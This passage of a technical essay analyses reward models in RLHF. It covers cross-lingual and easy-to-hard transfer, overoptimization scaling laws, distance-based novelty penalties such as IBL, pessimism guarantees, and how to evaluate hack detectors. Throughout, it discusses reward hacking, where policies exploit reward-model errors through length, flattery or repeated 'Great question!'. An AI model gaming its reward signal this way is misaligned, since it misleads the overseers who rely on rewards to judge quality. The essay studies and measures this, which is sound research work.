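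All 22 combinations of a reward model with a foreign language had a win rate above 50%, and 12 of them beat the same-language reward model. The consistency across combinations is better evidence than the individual differences, which are unreliable because people judged only 100 pairs for each best-of-64 result and 250 for each reinforcement learning result. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the Spanish reward model's 3.8-point lead on English dialogue could easily be chance.

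Wu and colleagues suggest why the foreign reward models succeeded. A reward model trained on Spanish may learn to overrate certain Spanish words that happened to be common in preferred answers. A policy that writes Spanish can exploit this mistake, but one that writes English rarely uses those words. If so, moving to unfamiliar answers removes some opportunities for reward hacking. To test this, they fitted a simple model that predicts a summary's reward from its words, ignoring their order. It explained 65% of the variation in reward when the summaries were in the reward model's own language and 63% when they were not. The difference is in the predicted direction but is too small to be strong evidence.

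Other biases do transfer, such as a preference for long answers, which works in any language. The dialogue reward models agreed with a length-only rule in 72.6% of comparisons, whereas two unrelated models of the same accuracy would be expected to agree in 56.6%. The Russian reward model, trained on only 2,627 comparisons, picked the better English reply 56.6% of the time, compared with 66.1% for the length rule. The amount of training data mattered as well as the language. The English reward model, trained on 22,076 comparisons, picked the better Russian reply 76.3% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the Russian model, although there were only 135 Russian test pairs.

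Whether a distance score would have flagged any of these answers depends on the reference set. In the best-of-64 experiments, the SFT model wrote the Spanish answers, so they count as familiar if the reference set is SFT answers. They might be far from the English comparisons that trained the reward model, but a multilingual network may give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, and Wu and colleagues did not measure embedding distances. They measured the policies' KL divergence from the SFT model, which ranged from 0.01 to 4.37 on summaries, and found no clear relationship with the win rate.

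### From easy problems to hard ones

In mathematics, researchers can check the final answer instead of relying on raters. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, and used them to judge solutions at levels 4 and 5. The main reward models assess each step of a solution as well as its result. The idea is that checking a step may require less skill than finding it, so the ability to check could extend to problems that the language model can't yet solve reliably.

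Such a reward model can be used for weighted voting. The language model writes many solutions to a problem, and each solution counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted by its reward. This consistently beat a plain majority vote over the same number of solutions, by a larger margin on harder problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% accuracy on a test of 500 problems from all five levels. The advantage on hard problems implies that the reward model's scores carried useful information about them, even though it had seen no labelled solutions to hard problems.

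Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 28.8% to 34.0% on the 500 test problems, but most of the gain came from easy ones. Of the 262 hard problems, the SFT model solved 39 and the trained policy solved 42. A policy that practised only on easy problems, with rewards only for correct final answers, solved 40, so using the easy-trained reward model on hard problems may have added two.

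In one case, performance fell when the reward model guided training. After repeated rounds of direct preference optimization on easy problems, the same 7-billion-parameter model also solved 42 hard problems. When Sun and colleagues added hard problems to its training, scored only by the reward model trained on easy problems, it solved 28. The reward model may have preferred faulty solutions, or this training method may have been more sensitive to the reward model's mistakes. The second explanation has some support, since performance did not fall under proximal policy optimization with the same kind of reward model.

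Sun and colleagues found similar transfer in programming. They trained reward models on introductory exercises from the APPS collection and used them to choose among programs for harder tasks. With a 34-billion-parameter model, programs chosen from 16 candidates passed 25.8% of the tests on interview-level questions, compared with 14.5% for a single candidate. On competition-level questions, choosing from four candidates raised the pass rate from 4.4% to 10.5%, but choosing from 16 gave no further improvement (10.0%).

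### Where transfer fails

More recent work includes clear failures. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies reward models trained on labels from a weaker model. One method did very well on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, but its transfer score on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons was negative. Both datasets are about harmlessness, so a shared topic was not enough for transfer. ANCHOR, a method designed to improve transfer, helped in several cases but did not guarantee a gain for every pair of datasets.

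*RM-OPD* (2026) reports mixed results for generative reward models, which write out a judgment instead of only producing a number. Its training method combines the skills of specialists in three domains. On ordinary chat outside those domains, accuracy was 61.0%, against 59.4% for the untrained starting model and 58.1% for a model trained on all three domains at once. On creative writing, where one would most expect good answers to look unusual, the method beat the mixed-domain model by 5.3 points when choosing the best of several texts but lost to it by 2.8 points when comparing two.

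An unfamiliar style can also mislead a reward model when the topic is familiar. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that a reward model's accuracy is highly sensitive to a change in the family of language models that wrote the answers, for example when a reward model trained on Qwen's answers scores Llama's. The rewards implied by direct preference optimization did especially badly, with accuracy up to 7% lower when a different policy wrote the answers. A reward model can therefore score a correct solution too low because it is written differently from the solutions in the training data.

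*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) reports a more direct experiment, in which answers were altered in four ways that should not affect which of two answers is better. The reward model ranked the better answer higher less often after the alterations. Adding altered examples to the training data, which raised the number of Anthropic comparisons from 42,537 to 46,790, made the model more resistant. We would expect this if the errors came from too little data, as the statistical argument for distance scores assumes. But the ranking can change because the better answer lost points or because the worse one gained them, so the result does not show how often reward models underrate a good answer for being odd. Researchers have generally published average declines like this rather than individual correct answers that a reward model marked down.

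### Why better answers tend to be unfamiliar

Reinforcement learning is supposed to improve on the SFT model by producing answers that the SFT model would rarely have written. So when the reference set consists of SFT answers, some of the better answers will be far from it in embedding space.

Suppose the SFT model uses a particularly good method in one answer out of 200, and these answers look different from the rest. They make up 0.5% of the reference set, so a threshold that flags the most distant 1% could flag all of them. If the policy learns to use the method in half of its answers, the same threshold could flag half of its output.

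SFT answers can be a poor reference on difficult tasks. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, one 7-billion-parameter SFT model solved 12.2% of the hard problems, so about seven in eight of its solutions to them were wrong. A developer who used those solutions as the reference set would be measuring how much a new solution differs from mostly wrong ones. A correct solution might still lie close to them, because it can share their layout and vocabulary, but its closeness would not be evidence of quality.

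The best-known example of a good choice that looked unfamiliar comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised professional commentators, some of whom first took it for a mistake. Envisioning's *Move 37*, a secondhand glossary entry, reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing the move at roughly one in ten thousand.

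AlphaGo could make this estimate because it contained a model of human play. *AlphaGo*, a January 2016 Google Research blog post, describes the system's two neural networks. The policy network predicts the next move, which narrows the search to promising moves, and the value network predicts the winner from a given position. According to Okun, who reported for the American Go Association from a 2017 summit, this version was trained on hundreds of thousands of games by skilled humans. AlphaGo also learned from games against itself, and its developers used the results to train the value network.

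During a game, AlphaGo tried out possible continuations many times before choosing a move. In simplified form, each trial began with the move that had the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the move's trials so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the probability of the move according to the model of human play, n is the number of trials of the move, N is the number of trials of all moves in the position, and c is a constant. The second term steers the program toward moves that people would play, and it shrinks as a move accumulates trials.

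Suppose c is 5 and all trials so far have gone to a popular move with P = 0.4 and an average result of 0.10. An unusual move has P = 0.0001, no trials, and a starting Q of 0. After 10,000 trials, the popular move has a total of 0.12 and the unusual one 0.05. After about 48,000 trials, both totals are about 0.11, and the unusual move gets its first trial. If the result is 0.2, its total becomes about 0.25 and the search keeps returning to it. If the result is −0.3, the search goes back to the popular move. A low P delays a move's first trial, but after that, whether the search keeps trying the move depends on its results.

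Bailey likewise argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the real move must have had a very high Q to overcome its low probability. Q came partly from the value network and partly from quick simulated games played to the end, so it was based on evidence about winning rather than resemblance to human play. A distance penalty, by contrast, subtracts the same amount from a far answer however often similar answers turn out to be good, because D(z) contains no information about results.

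What counts as unfamiliar also changed as AlphaGo improved. Okun reports that a later version, AlphaGo Master, trained on games that its predecessors had played against themselves. Moves that were rare among humans but common in those games would no longer have been unusual relative to its training data. A reference set of SFT answers, by contrast, stays fixed during reinforcement learning unless developers add new answers that they have checked.

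Good unfamiliar moves are easier to recognize in Go because every game has a winner. Mathematics with known answers and programs with tests offer a similar check, so Sun and colleagues could tell whether their reward model had helped. Advice about feeding deer has no such check. Even in Go, AlphaGo's evaluations were less reliable in unusual positions. In the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost, Lee played a move it had not predicted, and it kept rating its own position too highly for several moves.

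### How far to trust a high score on a far answer

A reward model has no game results to correct it, so its scores for answers far from its preference data depend on how well it extrapolates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the mismatch between a reward model's accuracy on the preference data and on the optimized policy's answers the "reward-model generalization gap." The survey of reward models for reasoning cites experiments in which scores varied much more on out-of-distribution data than on familiar data.

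Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point among both near and far answers, and independent reward errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for near answers and 1.5 for far ones. If scores are measured from the average, an answer's expected quality is its score multiplied by the share of the score variance that comes from quality. That share is 1/1.25 = 80% for near answers and 1/3.25 = 31% for far ones.

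A near answer with a score of 3 has an expected quality of 2.4. A far answer with the same score has an expected quality of 0.9, and its quality could easily be anywhere between 0.1 and 1.8. It is better than a near answer that scores 1 only about 55% of the time. The far answer is still probably above average, so it would usually be wrong to treat it as a hack, but it would also be wrong to take its score at face value. Low scores for far answers are also probably too extreme. A far answer with a score of −3 has an expected quality of −0.9, and a distance penalty would lower its score further.

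The case for far answers is weaker when a policy picks whichever answer scores highest. If it could choose among 1,000 near answers and 1,000 far ones, the best near score would be about 3.6 on average and the best far score about 5.8. The policy would therefore usually pick a far answer with an expected quality of 1.8 over a near one whose expected quality is 2.9. This is a good reason to be cautious about far answers with very high scores, but the far answer it picked would still be much better than a typical answer of either kind.

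## Estimating what a novelty penalty costs

Reward models score outliers in embedding space less reliably than other answers, so developers have a reason to discount those scores. But a distance penalty also discounts outliers whose scores are right, and the policy loses some improvement as a result. This loss is harder to measure than the penalty's benefit because it consists of answers that the policy never learns to write.

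### Which answers the penalty makes unprofitable

Miao and colleagues call their distance penalty IBL, short for information bottleneck latent regularization. Instead of the average reward, the policy maximizes the average of

r(y) − γ × D(y)

where r(y) is the reward model's score for an answer y, D(y) is its Mahalanobis distance from the average SFT answer in InfoRM's embedding space, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers recommend a γ of 0.1, so every 10 units of distance cost one point. A far answer is then worth writing only if its score exceeds that of a near answer by more than a tenth of the difference in distance.

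The table shows this rule applied to the invented answers about red wine, with invented scores and distances. We assume that the user would slightly prefer the couplets to the list.

| Answer | Deserved score | Reward model's score | Distance | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy numbered list | 2 | 2 | 11 | 0.9 |
| The same list, starting with a hot tumble dryer | −3 | 2 | 11 | 0.9 |
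| The right steps in rhyming couplets | 3 | 3 | 25 | 0.5 |
| "Great question!" forty times | −4 | 4 | 40 | 0.0 |

Without the penalty, the policy would learn to write "Great question!" forty times. With it, the policy would learn to write one of the two lists, and the reward would not favor the safe one. The couplets should score highest, but they score below the hack without the penalty and below both lists with it. They would come first only if γ were between 0.067 and 0.071, since the hack would score highest below that range and the lists would score higher than the couplets above it.

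The distance penalty also affects how often the policy writes the couplets when developers use a KL penalty. With a KL penalty of strength τ = 0.5, the probability of the couplets relative to the correct list rises to about 7 times its value under the SFT model if there is no distance penalty, and falls to less than half that value if there is one.

The penalty also lowers the scores of ordinary answers. A typical SFT answer, at a distance of about 11.3 in 128 dimensions, loses 1.1 points, while an answer exactly at the average would lose nothing. The SFT model almost never writes such an answer, but the policy gets a higher reward by moving toward the average, so the formula favors answers that are more average than the reference answers. Developers could avoid this by penalizing only distance beyond an outlier threshold, such as 13. In the example, the list would then stay at 2 points and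 the couplets would drop to 1.8, so the list would still win, but by much less.

### True quality rises and then falls

Whether a policy should stay close to its starting point depends on how its real quality changes as it moves away. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this change in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model in place of people, as the later InfoRM simulation did. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, mostly for training smaller reward models, and then scored the policies optimized against those smaller models.

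They optimized in two ways: best-of-n sampling, the method behind the best-of-64 summaries, and reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model, while the small model's score kept rising. Two simple formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: quality = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: quality = d(a − b × ln d)

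Here d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, and quality is the improvement over that model. The number a describes how fast quality improves at first, b describes how strongly the reward model's mistakes reduce it, and both depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after experiments with n up to 1,000, and its predictions were accurate when they tested it with n up to 60,000.

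The figures below come from the best-of-n formula with illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a value of n, the number of answers to choose from.

| Distance d | KL divergence (d²) | Answers to choose from (n) | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1 |
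| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Quality peaks at a distance of 2. A developer who caps the distance at 1 gives up a quarter of the possible gain. Policies at distances 1 and 3 are equally good. A policy past the peak is still better than the starting model until its distance reaches 4, and becomes worse only beyond that.

The quality lost to a cap also depends on the reward model. If the reward model is poor and b is 0.5, quality peaks at a distance of 1, so a cap at 1 loses nothing. If b is 0.125, quality peaks at 2 points at a distance of 4, but a policy capped at 1 reaches only 0.875, less than half of the possible gain. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more preference data generally led to higher gold scores. A developer who improves the reward model but keeps the old cap is therefore likely to lose more and more of the possible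 gain.

The d in these formulas describes a whole policy, unlike D(y), which is the embedding distance of one answer. The curves show what kind of trade-off to expect, but a developer can't use them to set an outlier threshold or choose γ. Even KL divergence isn't comparable across methods. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n sampling to reach the same quality, and Gao and colleagues warn against such comparisons.

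### What the fall in quality implies

The fall in the gold score is evidence for caution. In the simplest explanation of reward hacking, each score is the true quality plus random noise, as in the example of 1,000 candidate answers at the start of training. Gao and colleagues show that if the noise is independent of quality and both follow bell curves, expected quality always rises with the score, though more slowly. Since the gold score fell, the reward models must have made some other kind of error. Their errors may have been larger where optimization led, as advocates of a distance penalty expect.

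A similar pattern appears in methods such as direct preference optimization, which train a policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The paper also tested a correction for length, the best-known exploit. The correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not prevent win rate from declining and may have made the decline worse, so removing one known bias doesn't make a large divergence safe.

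One weakness of this evidence is that the experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth, although the gold model is itself a reward model trained on human judgments. If a policy found an answer that people would love but that was unlike anything in the gold model's training data, the gold model might score it too low, and the experiment would record a loss. The curves are therefore more reliable about exploits of the small models than about improvements of this kind.

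### How far the preference data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find a clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence that developers allow, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

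√min(ln M, K)

If the KL limit K is below ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, the policy can't use everything the reward model has learned. Raising K above ln M doesn't increase the achievable gain, and it gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The best limit is therefore roughly proportional to ln M, which grows very slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises ln M from 9.2 to 13.8, which justifies a KL limit about 1.5 times as large and increases the achievable gain by only about 22%.

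The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments. As in the 2022 study, a large reward model (this time with 70 billion parameters) supplied the labels, and the researchers trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons.

The theory behind the formula assumes that each answer's quality is drawn independently, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. An answer that appears in no comparison therefore always has average expected quality, and a policy can't gain by choosing it. If real answers were like this, a distance penalty would sacrifice no quality, because nobody could tell good unfamiliar answers from bad ones. Real reward models are better at telling them apart. For example, one trained on Spanish judgments improved English summaries.

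The close fit still suggests that learning from similar answers does not remove the ceiling in practice. But the experiments used best-of-n sampling and policy tilting, which reweights the starting model's answers. Both choose among answers the starting model could already write. Reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step and can reach answers the starting model would almost never produce, so it may gain or lose more by moving far from that model.

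### What pessimism guarantees

The derivation of the distance penalty as a form of pessimism is sometimes taken as proof that the penalty is safe. Pessimism does come with a guarantee, and its limits are easiest to see when a learner chooses a single answer. Write Γ(y) for the margin of uncertainty around the score of an answer y, and assume that every answer's deserved score lies within its margin. A pessimistic learner chooses the answer with the highest value of r(y) − Γ(y). Call its choice c. For any other answer y,

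deserved score of c ≥ r(c) − Γ(c) ≥ r(y) − Γ(y) ≥ deserved score of y − 2Γ(y)

The first step holds because c's deserved score can't be below the range its margin allows, the second because the learner preferred c to y, and the third because y's deserved score can't be above the range its margin allows. So the learner's choice c is worse than any other answer y by at most twice y's margin.

If the best near answer has a margin of 0.25 points, the learner will choose something at most half a point worse than that answer. If the couplets have a margin of 2 points, the learner's choice could be up to four points worse than the couplets without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee therefore ensures that the learner does nearly as well as the answers that the data cover, but not that it finds a better one outside them.

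Jin, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse the general problem, in which a learner makes a series of decisions using a fixed dataset and can't try anything out. Their algorithm subtracts a measure of uncertainty from its estimates, so it doesn't choose an option that looks good only because the data contain few and misleading examples of it. They prove that no other policy can do better given the dataset. For problems with a linear structure, this holds up to factors that depend on the size of the problem. The theory for preference data is similar. Aouad and colleagues summarize Zhu and colleagues as showing that, if the data meet a coverage requirement, a pessimistic learner succeeds where one that trusts its estimates may fail.

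"Best effort" describes what anyone can achieve with the data they already have and leaves open how much a policy could improve if developers collected more. Jin and colleagues point out that their penalty is the exploration bonus used by learners who can interact with the world, with the sign reversed. A learner who can test the couplets should try them because their quality is so uncertain. Developers who can still ask raters for new comparisons are partly in this position.

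Hahami and colleagues derive both signs from one framework. If the possible rewards of an answer follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the adjusted reward is

μ + σ²/(2τ) or μ − σ²/(2τ)

where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. An answer with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 is worth 4 points or 2 points when τ is 0.5. The plus sign comes from averaging over the possible rewards in the exponential form that KL-penalized training uses, and the minus sign comes from imagining an adversary who shifts the rewards towards the worst cases. The uncertainty is the same in both, so its size can't tell developers which sign to use. They choose the minus sign because they are worried about reward hacking.

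In this framework, a strong KL penalty shrinks the adjustment for uncertainty, and under a very strong one the average reward is nearly the best choice. A developer who adds a distance penalty on top of a strong KL penalty may therefore give up reward for protection the KL penalty already provides. Hahami and colleagues link the strengths of the two penalties for simplicity and note that developers could set them separately.

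### KL penalty versus distance penalty

The KL penalty and the distance penalty respond to different changes. Suppose the SFT model begins its laundry advice with "First, blot the stain" 99 times out of 100 and with "Start by blotting the stain" the other time, and the policy learns always to use the second opening. This change alone adds ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, to the KL divergence on that prompt, which is more than the whole divergence of the best policy in the worked example. The two openings probably have very similar embeddings, so a distance penalty would barely change. Miao and colleagues similarly argue that the KL penalty restricts the policy word by word, while IBL leaves it free to choose its words as long as the answer's embedding stays in a familiar region.

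Unlike a distance penalty, a KL penalty also penalizes a loss of variety. If the SFT model has 100 equally likely answers to a prompt and the policy always gives the same one, the KL divergence is again 4.6 nats. The distance penalty doesn't increase as long as that answer is no farther out than the others.

Gao and colleagues found that in their reinforcement learning experiments, the KL penalty made the policy stop sooner, but the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the strength of the penalty. They add that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds more generally, a KL penalty has roughly the same effect as ending training early.

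Miao and colleagues compared IBL against a KL penalty and against no penalty, using InfoRM as the reward model each time. They tried eight strengths for the KL penalty, from 0.0001 to 1, and used the best one. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers, and the table shows how often it preferred the IBL policy's answer and how often it preferred the other policy's. The remaining comparisons were ties.

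| Language model | Helpfulness, against KL | Helpfulness, against no penalty | Harmlessness, against KL | Harmlessness, against no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.0% to 13.0% | 28.2% to 24.2% | 30.0% to 24.2% | 39.2% to 16.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.4% to 16.8% | 25.8% to 20.8% | 32.0% to 26.0% | 43.6% to 17.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.7% to 15.9% | 31.5% to 19.4% | 33.3% to 27.2% | 42.0% to 20.3% |
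| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.2% to 17.0% | 31.5% to 28.1% | 31.6% to 27.5% | 34.8% to 19.6% |

The IBL policy won more often than it lost against the unpenalized policy in every cell. The same was true on the other two prompt sets in the main experiments, AlpacaFarm and PKU-SafeRLHF, making 16 comparisons in all. If the penalty seriously damaged ordinary answers, the IBL policy should have lost some of these comparisons.

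IBL's largest leads are over the KL penalty on helpfulness. On Llama 2 7B, the IBL policy won by 44 points against the KL-penalized policy but by only 4 points against the policy with no penalty. Most of the 44 points probably reflect harm from the KL penalty, which seems to have held the policy back where there was little reward hacking to prevent. The same policy handled both harmful and helpful requests, and a KL penalty strong enough for the harmful ones may have been too strong for the helpful ones.

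On harmlessness the pattern is reversed. IBL clearly beat no penalty but only narrowly beat the KL penalty. This fits the researchers' finding that InfoRM alone stopped hacking on helpful prompts but not on harmful ones, where the unpenalized policy got worse late in training. Some of IBL's lead over no penalty probably comes from preventing this decline, and a developer might get part of that lead by stopping training earlier.

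Miao and colleagues also ran an experiment with less reward hacking, in which the training set had two helpful prompts for every harmful one instead of equal numbers. IBL's lead over no penalty shrank to 26.3% against 24.0% on helpfulness and 28.5% against 19.8% on harmlessness. Distinguishing the 2.3-point lead on helpfulness from chance with 95% confidence would take about 3,600 independent comparisons. The penalty's benefit seems to depend on how much hacking there is to prevent, while any harm it does remains when hacking is rare.

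The choice of γ also gave more weight to the penalty's benefit than to its drawbacks, because the researchers compared values on the harmlessness prompts, where reward hacking was most common. They advise against values above 0.1 because the policy needs room to explore, so they expect a strong penalty to have drawbacks. A developer who tuned γ on helpful prompts might well choose a smaller value.

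### What GPT-4's judgments leave out

The IBL policy lost 24.2% of its helpfulness comparisons with the unpenalized Llama 2 policy. The penalty may have caused some of those losses by suppressing good answers that were outliers in embedding space. But a policy would lose about as often as it won against an equally good one, so we can't tell from the percentage how many losses happened this way.

The judge may not recognize good far answers either. Its task was to predict which answer most people would prefer, which is a hard standard for an unusual answer to meet. If 40% of users would love the couplets and 60% would prefer the list, a judge that follows its instructions will choose the list every time. The penalty would then always be judged correct on that prompt, even though it deprives 40% of users of the answer they wanted.

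GPT-4 can also miss an improvement that it lacks the knowledge to recognize. To judge a new proof or an unfamiliar treatment plan, it would have to work out whether the answer was right, but its instructions allow it only to rank the two answers. Such cases were probably rare in these experiments. The policies had 7 to 8 billion parameters, were weaker than the judge, and had learned from chatbot conversations. The prompts were mostly everyday and safety-related requests, and answers were limited to 512 tokens. Models of this size can write few answers that are both better than anything in the preference data and far from it, so a penalty would have few such answers to suppress.

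A more capable model may lose more from a novelty penalty, but this is conjecture. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher level, and that both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that a larger policy doesn't need to move further from its starting point. But the reward model in the main experiment had only 12 million parameters, and the gold model was no larger than the 6-billion-parameter policy, so the experiment was unlikely to detect improvements that the gold model couldn't recognize.

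GPT-4 would miss a loss of variety for a different reason. It compares only one answer from each policy at a time. A policy that gives every user who asks for a bedtime story the same excellent story about a lost fox could win every comparison against a policy that writes a different, slightly less polished story each time. A judge would need many answers to the same prompt to detect the loss.

### Separating the penalty from the reward model

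Preference training can reduce variety even without a distance penalty, because it makes high-scoring answers more likely and others less likely. Anyone who compares a penalized policy with the SFT model will therefore blame the penalty for changes that the reward model caused.

We can separate the two effects with a small example that has ten kinds of bedtime story. All ten are equally good, and the SFT model writes each one 10% of the time. Eight lie at a distance of 11 and two at a distance of 21. The reward model gives nine kinds the same score but overrates the story about the lost fox, one of the eight nearer kinds, by one point. With τ at 0.5 and γ at 0.1, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the following shares. The "effective number of kinds" is the number of equally common kinds that would give the same chance of two random stories being the same kind.

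| Training signal | Share of lost-fox stories | Share of far stories | Effective number of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| Reward only | 45% | 12% | 4.2 |
| Distance penalty only | 12% | 3% | 8.5 |
| Reward and distance penalty | 50% | 2% | 3.5 |

Most of the loss in overall variety comes from the reward model, which by itself cuts the effective number of kinds from 10 to 4.2. The penalty lowers this only a little further, to 3.5. But it also cuts the share of far stories from 12% to 2%, even though all of them were as good as the rest. A general measure of diversity would barely reflect this loss, because far stories were a small part of the output to begin with.

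The fair comparison is between two policies with the same reward model and KL penalty, only one of which has the distance penalty. The table's two rows with the reward are this comparison, and the SFT model is included only to show how much variety there was at the start. For a real policy, we would also need quality ratings for the far stories, since a penalty that removes only bad ones does no harm.

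Miao and colleagues compare InfoRM with and without IBL, which is the right design, and argue that IBL lets the policy explore more diverse answers than a KL penalty does. But the win rates they offer in support measure preference, not diversity. In their embedding plots, the IBL policy's answers form a more compact group that closely matches the SFT answers, which suggests less variety, if anything. They interpret this as a sign that hacking has disappeared, and GPT-4's hack labels support them. But the answers would also form this compact group if the policy had stopped writing good answers far from the SFT ones in embedding space, and GPT-4's three criteria for hacks would never detect that.

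## Testing a score and choosing what to do with flagged answers

When a policy's answers all lie close to the SFT answers, the policy may have stopped hacking, or it may have stopped writing good unusual answers. The distances can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to read the answers. Guérin and colleagues recommend judging any detector by the errors it catches, and a few hundred careful judgments are enough to do this for a distance score. The results also help in choosing what to do with flagged answers. If the flags are usually wrong, penalizing those answers can be harmful, but examining them more closely can still be useful.

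### Drawing the sample

To test a score, developers save the policy at several points during training and have each saved version answer the same prompts, because a score that works at one point may be useless at another. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) gives an idea of how large the difference can be. Two reward models learned from the same simulated preferences with different random seeds, and a "gold" reward model supplied the true quality of each answer. The correlation between the two models' disagreement and true quality was −0.05 on answers from the SFT model and −0.70 on answers from an adversarial model that sought out high disagreement. Disagreement accounted for less than 1% of the variation in quality in the first set and about half in the second. The paper warns that penalizing disagreement may only add noise to training.

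The same could easily happen with distance, though it is a different signal from disagreement between models. A policy resembles the SFT model early in training and may resemble the adversarial model later, so testing the score at only one of these points would make it look better or worse than it is.

At each checkpoint, developers compute the distances, divide the answers into near and far, and draw a random sample from each group, because a random sample of all the answers would contain few far ones. They also need to record what fraction of each group they drew. They should test a policy trained without a distance penalty, since a penalized policy writes few far answers to judge.

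### Judging the answers

Judges should see only the prompts and answers, in shuffled order, because they will probably look harder for faults in an answer they know is an outlier. Where there is a ground truth, such as the known solution to a mathematics problem or a program's tests, it should determine whether an answer is correct. Elsewhere, the judges should be careful raters with time and access to sources.

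A reward is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards, so raters should compare each answer with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. Suppose the reward model scores an answer 3 points above the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this implies that about 95% of people would prefer the answer. If only 2 of 10 careful raters prefer it, that 20% rate corresponds to a lead of ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4 points, so the reward model has overrated the answer by about 4.4 points. Ten raters give only a rough estimate, but even if 55% of all careful raters would prefer the answer, the error would still be about 2.8 points.

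Before looking at the results, developers should decide how far an answer must be overrated to count as an exploit, for example by more than one point. They should count underrated answers separately, since a penalty would lower scores that are already too low.

Errors should be measured in points, not as a proportion of a starting value. *Pessimism's Paradox* divided both the learned reward and the true accuracy by their values at the start of training, then took the difference between the two ratios. The zero of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, so the reward ratio has no fixed meaning, and the accuracy ratio becomes huge when the starting accuracy is near zero. In one of the three settings tested, the difference reached about −3 million. The paper's headline result, that policies with the strongest pull towards their starting point showed the most hacking, rests on the order of these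 three settings, which would occur by chance one time in six.

### Precision and recall

The judgments fill in the four cases (near or far, rightly or wrongly scored). In this invented example, a policy has written 1,000 answers:

| | Far | Near | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The distance score flags 150 answers, of which 60 are exploits, a precision of 40%. It flags 60 of the 100 exploits, a recall of 60%. Although most flagged answers are sound, a flagged answer is four times as likely to be an exploit as one picked at random.

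Suppose that earlier in training only 10 of the 1,000 answers are exploits, and the score flags the same percentages of exploits and sound answers. It then flags 6 exploits and 99 sound answers, so only about 6% of flags are correct, although recall is still 60%. A developer who measures precision at the end of training and assumes it was the same throughout will greatly overestimate how many of the early flags were correct.

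In practice, raters would judge only a sample of the 1,000 answers. If they judge 100 far answers and 100 near ones, they should find about 40 exploits among the far answers and 5 among the near ones. Scaling these counts up to the full groups gives 60 far exploits and about 43 near ones, for a recall of 58%. Dividing 40 by 45 without scaling would wrongly give 89%.

This figure is also very uncertain because it depends on five near answers. Five out of 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%, which would put recall anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Judging 400 near answers would narrow the range to roughly 50% to 70%. Developers can't estimate recall without judging near answers, though they may be tempted to skip this work because nobody has complained about those answers.

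Finally, raters can measure how good the 90 sound far answers are by comparing each one with a sound near answer to the same prompt. If they prefer the far answer 60% of the time, the far answers are about 0.4 points better, and a penalty would discourage better answers. Developers should also look at the best few far answers, because the average can hide excellent ones that a policy should learn from.

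### When the raters share the reward model's bias

Rater errors can make the distance score look better than it is. Suppose 30 of the 40 near exploits are padded, flattering or persuasive enough that the raters record them as sound. The same raters dislike unfamiliar styles and mark 30 of the 90 sound far answers as bad. They then report 90 far exploits and 10 near ones, so precision appears to be 60% and recall 90%, when the true figures are 40% and 60%.

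Adding more raters of the same kind won't correct a bias they share. Liu and colleagues describe models in which each rater has a reliability parameter that multiplies the difference between the two answers' scores. With a difference of one point, a rater with reliability 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and a rater with reliability 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. Averaging over many raters cancels this kind of unreliability, but not a shared taste for flattery, because raters who have that taste err in the same direction and can do so very consistently.

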